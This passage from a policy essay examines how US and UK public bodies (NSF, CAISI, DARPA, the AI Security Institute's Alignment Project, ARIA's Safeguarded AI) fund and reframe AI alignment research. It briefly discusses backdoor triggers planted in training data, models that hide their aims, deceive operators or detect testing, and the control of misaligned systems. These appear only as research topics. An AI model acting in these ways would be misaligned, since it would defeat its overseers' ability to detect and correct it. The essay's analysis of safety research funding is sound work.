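Less information is available about the second round. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* reproduces the abstract of one award, which runs from October 2024 to September 2027 and draws on control theory and the study of autonomous machines. Georgia Tech's grant for it is $400,000, according to the university's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. CPS-VO lists another award, for testing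 and repairing autonomous vehicle software in near-collision situations. But the site serves researchers working on computer-controlled physical systems, so it is unlikely to list a project on chatbots.

Several sentences in the Georgia Tech abstract are almost identical to sentences in the solicitation, including the statement that traditional systems are "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". A search for "anomalous and unsafe behavior" would find this project, but the phrase is NSF's. The part describing the applicant's own plan is about control theory. Software that compares the abstract with the solicitation would therefore exaggerate how closely the research matched NSF's aims.

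### Safety researchers widen their subject

In February 2025, the leader of the kitchen project organised a workshop for the programme's investigators. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them had a background in control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification) or cyber-physical systems (machines run by computers). This supports the result of the sort and is better evidence about the second round, because it covers investigators from both rounds.

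The organisers thought the group was too narrow, so they also invited specialists in language models and the theory of machine learning. The participants proposed research on AI agents, groups of interacting models, and systems such as DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length before answering. They wanted to understand which internal "circuits" of a language model produce harmful behaviour. If the investigators followed this agenda, their work would move closer to the philanthropy's original concern. A programme that mostly funded robot research may still have helped interest capable engineers in more general systems.

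But most of the workshop's ideas about language models came under the heading "Attacks and Defenses". The main worry was that an outsider might trick or corrupt a system, for instance by planting a hidden trigger in its training data. Researchers could use some of the same methods to look for aims that a system had acquired without an attacker. They would need to make that a goal, since a defence that assumes the system is cooperative may fail when it isn't.

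The participants also gave a good reason for public funding, which is that companies give safety less priority because they find it hard to make money from it. The workshop's report recommended a research programme focused on AI safety, but the last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. It expired rather than being cancelled, since the solicitation covered only two years, but an investigator hoping to move from robots to language models still had to find another funder.

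### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Britain had renamed its own institute a few months earlier. CAISI would remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and would be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

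*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (MacKenzie), welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Lutnick's remarks give some support to Carvao's reading. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

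The centre's new remit matters more than its name. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biological and chemical weapons can kill huge numbers of people, so a large part of catastrophic-risk AI research remained within the remit. Loss of control was not among his examples, though they did not exclude it. An official who wanted to study it would have had to argue that it was a demonstrable risk.

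That requirement is reasonable for a body that tests finished products, but it is a poor rule for choosing research. Nobody can demonstrate that a model hides its aims until researchers have developed a way to detect those aims. If officials fund the research only after such a demonstration, they will depend on companies and philanthropies to do the early work, or on an accident to reveal the problem.

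### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, offered more to alignment researchers than the renaming had suggested. In a passage on interpretability, control and robustness, officials acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so it is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme with CAISI and NSF on the problem, and that the next national plan for AI research give it priority.

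Here the government itself uses the near-term framing. Alignment researchers and the military both want to understand a model's inner workings, the researchers because the model might have dangerous aims and the military so that it can use the model. Their interests will conflict if the experiments show that nobody should deploy it.

The plan provided no money, since only Congress can do that, but DARPA's AI Forge programme appears to follow its recommendation. AI Forge covers agents that can tell when they are being tested and the containment of systems with diverging goals. These topics are closer to alignment than most projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, even though a philanthropy concerned with advanced AI helped fund that programme and AI Forge is a military programme under an administration that had removed "safety" from the institute's name.

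Other federal money has funded language model research that does not directly address alignment. TRAILS, a university institute for trustworthy AI, reports that DARPA awarded $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University. The team is developing tests to help guarantee that language models are robust and accurate.

The word "trustworthy" doesn't have to lead funders towards such topics. Schmidt Sciences also uses it in its private programme, but explicitly asks for methods for overseeing systems with superhuman capabilities, so a reviewer there can hardly reject a proposal for being about systems that don't yet exist.

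### Federal money and the centre's work in 2026

Federal support for AI grew in 2026, but most of the new money was for using AI or giving researchers access to it. The $5 billion that Kovac reported in July was to boost AI in scientific research. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) described a call that would initially support ten regional hubs. The program's $100 million is five times the announced budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A nearby hub may help an alignment researcher who needs computing power, but she will still need a grant to pay her staff. In August, NIST (2026) joined the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

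A small alignment programme has few defenders in a large federal budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for agencies including NSF, NASA and the Commerce and Justice Departments. The $10 million a year that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would be about one dollar in 8,100, similar to the fraction spent on NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals when the Senate cancelled it.

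CAISI's position was also insecure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*), and supporters also wanted Congress to authorise the centre's funding. Until such a bill passes, a commerce secretary can reorganise the centre again as easily as Lutnick did. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

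By November the centre still had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, and said that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. Secrecy can be justified for tests involving weapons or unreleased models, but other scientists cannot build on unpublished work. Nobody outside government can tell whether the centre is studying loss of control or has left the subject to DARPA.

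## United Kingdom: alignment research under "security"

Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name a few months before the United States did the same. The British institute then set up a public fund with "alignment" in its title, so a funding body can use near-term policy language in its own name without using it for its grants.

### What the new name kept and removed

When Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, he wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer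 focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle (2025) gave the details ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Other parts of Kyle's department would deal with bias.

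Near the end of the letter, Kyle raised loss of control without using the phrase. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country had to take these risks seriously even though nobody yet knew how large they were. This was more useful to alignment researchers than Howard Lutnick's promise that the American centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", because a British official who wanted to study deception could quote the letter without first showing that any model was deceiving anyone.

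The security label therefore protected research on loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, added research on crime, and removed research on bias, which is already harming people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" and mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Loi and colleagues had worried that concern about extinction would displace work on present harms, but here a near-term label displaced it. An alignment researcher at the institute may have benefited because fewer subjects competed for the same staff, unless work on fraud replaced the work on bias.

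Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection, fearing that officials acting "under the banner of security" would examine the most advanced models superficially and approve them too early. The British institute was working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which Khlaaf took as a sign that the government wanted to use these models for defence. They are vulnerable to cyberattack, and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf wanted evaluators kept separate from industry.

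Kyle's letter says only that the two bodies assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of AI together, which is not the same as approving a model for military use. But the point about independence is strong, because testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason not to annoy it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access.

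### Whether loss of control survived

The institute moved closer to the intelligence services for a time when Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His appointment seemed to confirm the focus on national security. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then the government had scrapped Kyle's old department.

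Loss of control was still on the institute's agenda. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without human involvement. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

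Burnham said that day that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle in the headline of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, so he could easily have spoken only about ordinary security.

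The government still justified the money more narrowly. In October it had announced an additional £120 million for the institute, arguing that Britain would only get the economic benefits of AI if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Alignment research could fit under the last of these, but officials could also spend all £120 million on cyber and biological threats and stay within that justification.

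### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The two questions in its solicitation, AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, are how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security", even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Casper and Mindermann would call the first control, and the second is alignment in the plainest sense. "Collective security" is the only near-term phrase in either question, and it excludes nothing that an alignment researcher would want to study, so our researcher could submit her question about deception almost word for word.

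The British fund started with about $20 million, a large sum for the field. According to a calculation in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this research, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Officials shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of the applications. The response shows that calling the work "alignment" did not scare people away, but it doesn't show that the world had 800 teams of alignment researchers, because grants of up to £1 million gave people a reason to present their work as alignment research. The institute had also invited people who had never considered the subject,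 and had arranged its research questions by academic discipline to help them.

By February 2026 other funders had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the projects were in eight countries and that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, as did philanthropies and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

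The institute described three of the projects in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make deception and hidden aims less likely.
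- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which no employer can do with an employee, and this may offer new ways to influence how the system behaves.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With present optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

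LawZero's project is plainly alignment research, and so is the economists' project, if their results apply to real systems. The Stanford project is harder to classify because its team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want anyway. Ren and colleagues' warning about safetywashing applies here, and only the results of the steering experiments can address it. The institute picked these three examples to show the range of its portfolio, so they don't show what share of the other 57 projects is alignment research. Still, none of the three is a conventional security project, whereas six of the first 11 projects in the American Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme were about robots, vehicles or power grids.

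The selection process helps explain the difference. Officials first judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They then helped shortlisted applicants explain how their research would lead to safer AI, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The AI Security Institute lists Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment organisation Redwood Research, among the advisers who guide the fund's direction. Unlike NSF, the British fund did not demand guarantees that suited control engineers, and the people around it thought loss of control was worth studying.

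### Growth, trust and company money

Ministers described the same grants differently. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research tackled it directly. The press release said that progress on alignment would support the use of systems that raise productivity, shorten medical scans and create jobs. It also said that without such progress, powerful models might become hard to control.

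None of the published selection criteria mentions growth or adoption, so ministers seem to have described the research in those terms without changing its content. Glantz and Albers found something similar at Stanford, where the Pentagon kept its own descriptions of professors' projects. The ministers' language could cause trouble if a project finds that people should trust AI less, which may disappoint a minister who has promised that alignment research will increase trust.

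OpenAI and Anthropic might be disappointed too, since they help pay for research that could count against their own products. NSF barred employees of its philanthropic partner from taking part in proposals, but the British announcements mention no such rule for companies. Still, a company that wanted only convenient research could do it in its own laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the fund began, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies tends to stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. For that reason, funding an economist to study memory is a reasonable use of public money, even if she doesn't succeed.

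In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the government both promised a second round that summer, but it did not take place. The institute now says in a notice, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Much depends on the terms of those other grants. The institute already had a Challenge Fund, opened three weeks after the renaming, for questions in "AI safety and security" such as cyberattacks and misuse. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, each project can receive up to £200,000, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. An alignment researcher could apply to such a fund, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that monthly milestones would draw her towards work she could finish and measure in a month, and a search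 for hidden aims may produce no results for a year.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and argue that the institute should not become a research funder at all, because they think its technical staff are scarce and should concentrate on work that nobody else can do. But those staff helped make the Alignment Project unusual. A general research council could have distributed £27 million, but it would have had fewer people able to tell a promising alignment proposal from ordinary research relabelled as alignment.

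### Resolution

Some of the people who ran the fund soon left to start Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded in June 2026. It brings together members of the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Irving leads Resolution. The launch announcement still listed him as the institute's chief scientist, but in *Reflections on AISI* he explains that he was leaving to return to California for family reasons and would stay on only as an adviser.

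In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution says $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms the total and calls it its largest AI safety grant ever.

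At the October 2026 exchange rate, $160 million is about £119 million. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, and almost exactly the extra sum the government promised the entire institute three months later. The guaranteed part alone is about three times the Project's total. In July 2025 the British fund was larger than a year of the leading philanthropy's alignment grants, but within a year that philanthropy had made a single grant larger than the fund.

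Resolution also didn't need near-term policy language. Its founders write that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years, that alignment may not be ready in time, and that all their research ideas could fail. If they find only obstacles, they intend to publicise them. Fox wanted a government fund to answer this same question of whether alignment is possible, but it is hard to imagine a minister announcing such a grant as a way to increase trust.

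This doesn't prove that plain language raises more money than near-term language. Coefficient Giving already cared about catastrophic risk, so the applicants didn't need to reframe their work. The founders' departure also doesn't show that the security label drove them out. Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased. He had joined expecting to advise on policy, because he believed that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies. His time at the institute persuaded him that independent research mattered too. This outcome counts as help by the tests set out at the start, because trained people kept working on the subject and found support for it elsewhere.

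The public programme lost its chief scientist and several alignment researchers in the summer when it was supposed to hold its second round. The institute has not said whether this is why the round did not happen, but a sympathetic official can protect a programme only while she is there.

Relying on one large philanthropic grant also has drawbacks. Resolution has no other funder for now, so it would be as vulnerable to its funder changing its mind as AI researchers once were with ARPA. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years but does not plan to recruit beginners who need much supervision, and its founders admit that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer people to train beginners. The Alignment Project's grants started at £50,000 and went to researchers in many disciplines, which is a better way to find out whether an economist or a cognitive scientist has something to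 contribute.

### Mathematical guarantees for powerful AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious and risky research, has spent more on a related idea. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began with a thesis by the programme's director, David Dalrymple. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, names the danger openly, quoting the statement in which leading AI researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

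Dalrymple thought that the usual safety tests could not deal with this danger. An evaluator puts a list of questions to a model and counts the unsafe answers. If there are some, the model has a problem, but if there are none, it may still behave badly on a question that nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation:

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p

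Here C is one set of conditions in which the AI might work, I is the full range of conditions experts consider plausible, and p is the highest risk people will accept. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce such a limit. AI models would first help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise definition of harm. People would audit both. Researchers would then train an AI agent for the task, and other AI models would search for a proof that it stays within the limit. The agent would be deployed only if the proof passed a check. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous effort, so a small, thoroughly tested program could do it even if nobody trusted the AI that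 found the proof.

The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model behind it. If the experts' model of the power grid leaves out the operators, a proof about the grid cannot rule out the AI misleading them. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple expected to start with narrow tasks, and named electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as candidates. The demonstration had to be in a field where full use of the system would be worth billions of pounds.

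That requirement was part of Dalrymple's argument about safety, though it resembles ordinary near-term framing. In the thesis, countries and companies choose between racing ahead with unrestricted AI and agreeing to use very powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. No one would keep to the agreement if breaking it were much more profitable. Dalrymple estimated that the agreement could hold if the slower path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. The economic benefits were therefore meant to make catastrophe easier to prevent, and removing them from the proposal would have weakened the case for the original aim.

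### The pivot to cybersecurity

ARIA had reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for this system. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected, and that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply most of what the non-profit was meant to develop. He had already thought it likely that no applicant would win. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

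According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then dropped a planned second phase on power grids, supply chains and similar systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain to find out where a safeguarded AI would be useful. Like the aeronautical engineers on Whirlwind, its members had joined a programme that later shifted to a more urgent use. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

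Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for verification, which means proving mathematically that software or equipment does what its designers intended. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

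| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problem | Advanced AI might cause human extinction | AI writes software faster than people can check it |
| Main thing to verify | The behaviour of an AI agent in its surroundings | Software, hardware and control systems, often made by AI |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
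| Hoped-for result | Agreement to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Cheap, widespread verification and a more resilient society |

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tried to break it. ARIA had also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

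### Drift, adaptation or another route

A critic could call this goal drift without much exaggeration. The programme set out to restrain powerful AI and now mainly uses AI to make secure software, which governments wanted anyway. The 2026 thesis doesn't mention extinction. A firewall with a perfect proof will keep out intruders, human or artificial, but the proof won't show whether the AI that wrote the firewall has aims of its own.

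The drift was sound if the researchers learned something that justified it and would have made the same change with unrestricted money. The decision about the £18 million easily meets both conditions. Dalrymple could point to published measurements of AI progress, and it makes little sense to pay a non-profit to develop what companies will soon sell. No minister or outside funder appears in ARIA's account of the decision.

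ARIA said it dropped the other applications because fast progress had disproved its assumption that dangerous dual-use models might not become openly available. This reason is also better than it first looks, because a gatekeeper restrains an AI system only if whoever runs the system agrees to use one. Once anybody can download a dangerous model, some people will run it without a gatekeeper, and their potential victims will need stronger defences.

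The judgement about international agreement is weaker because it is a political forecast, and Ammann's thesis offers no evidence for it. Six months later, Burnham was asking the G20 for an agreement on human control of AI. He may well fail, and an agreement on that general principle would fall far short of one on gatekeepers. But if governments do start to negotiate, they will want to know whether anyone can build a working gatekeeper, and ARIA has stopped funding the demonstrations meant to answer that question.

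ARIA says that its vision is unchanged, and the 2024 thesis partly supports this. Dalrymple already hoped then that the programme would build "civilisational resilience" and so make humanity less vulnerable to rogue AI, and secure software would help with that. ARIA has not changed the contracts for the original tools. Ammann still wants those tools to handle neural networks, for instance to prove that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. ARIA also supports alignment research elsewhere, as one of the backers of the Alignment Project.

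The two versions of the programme are most alike in their tools and much less alike in their theory of how those tools would prevent a catastrophe. In 2024 the programme offered an answer to the alignment problem, with proofs that were supposed to let people use an AI agent far more capable than themselves without trusting it. Now it partly depends on other people finding an answer. Ammann also wants to avoid blind trust, but concedes that how much the programme can get out of AI depends on how well aligned the models are. Whether they will stay reasonably steerable until 2030 is on Ammann's list of open questions.

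The £18 million was a sound adaptation. The move to cybersecurity was defensible, but it dropped part of the original aim. That part could still be recovered, because the tools will be open source and ARIA is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. If that call covers proofs about what an AI agent will do, as well as proofs about the code an agent has written, the programme will again address Dalrymple's original question.
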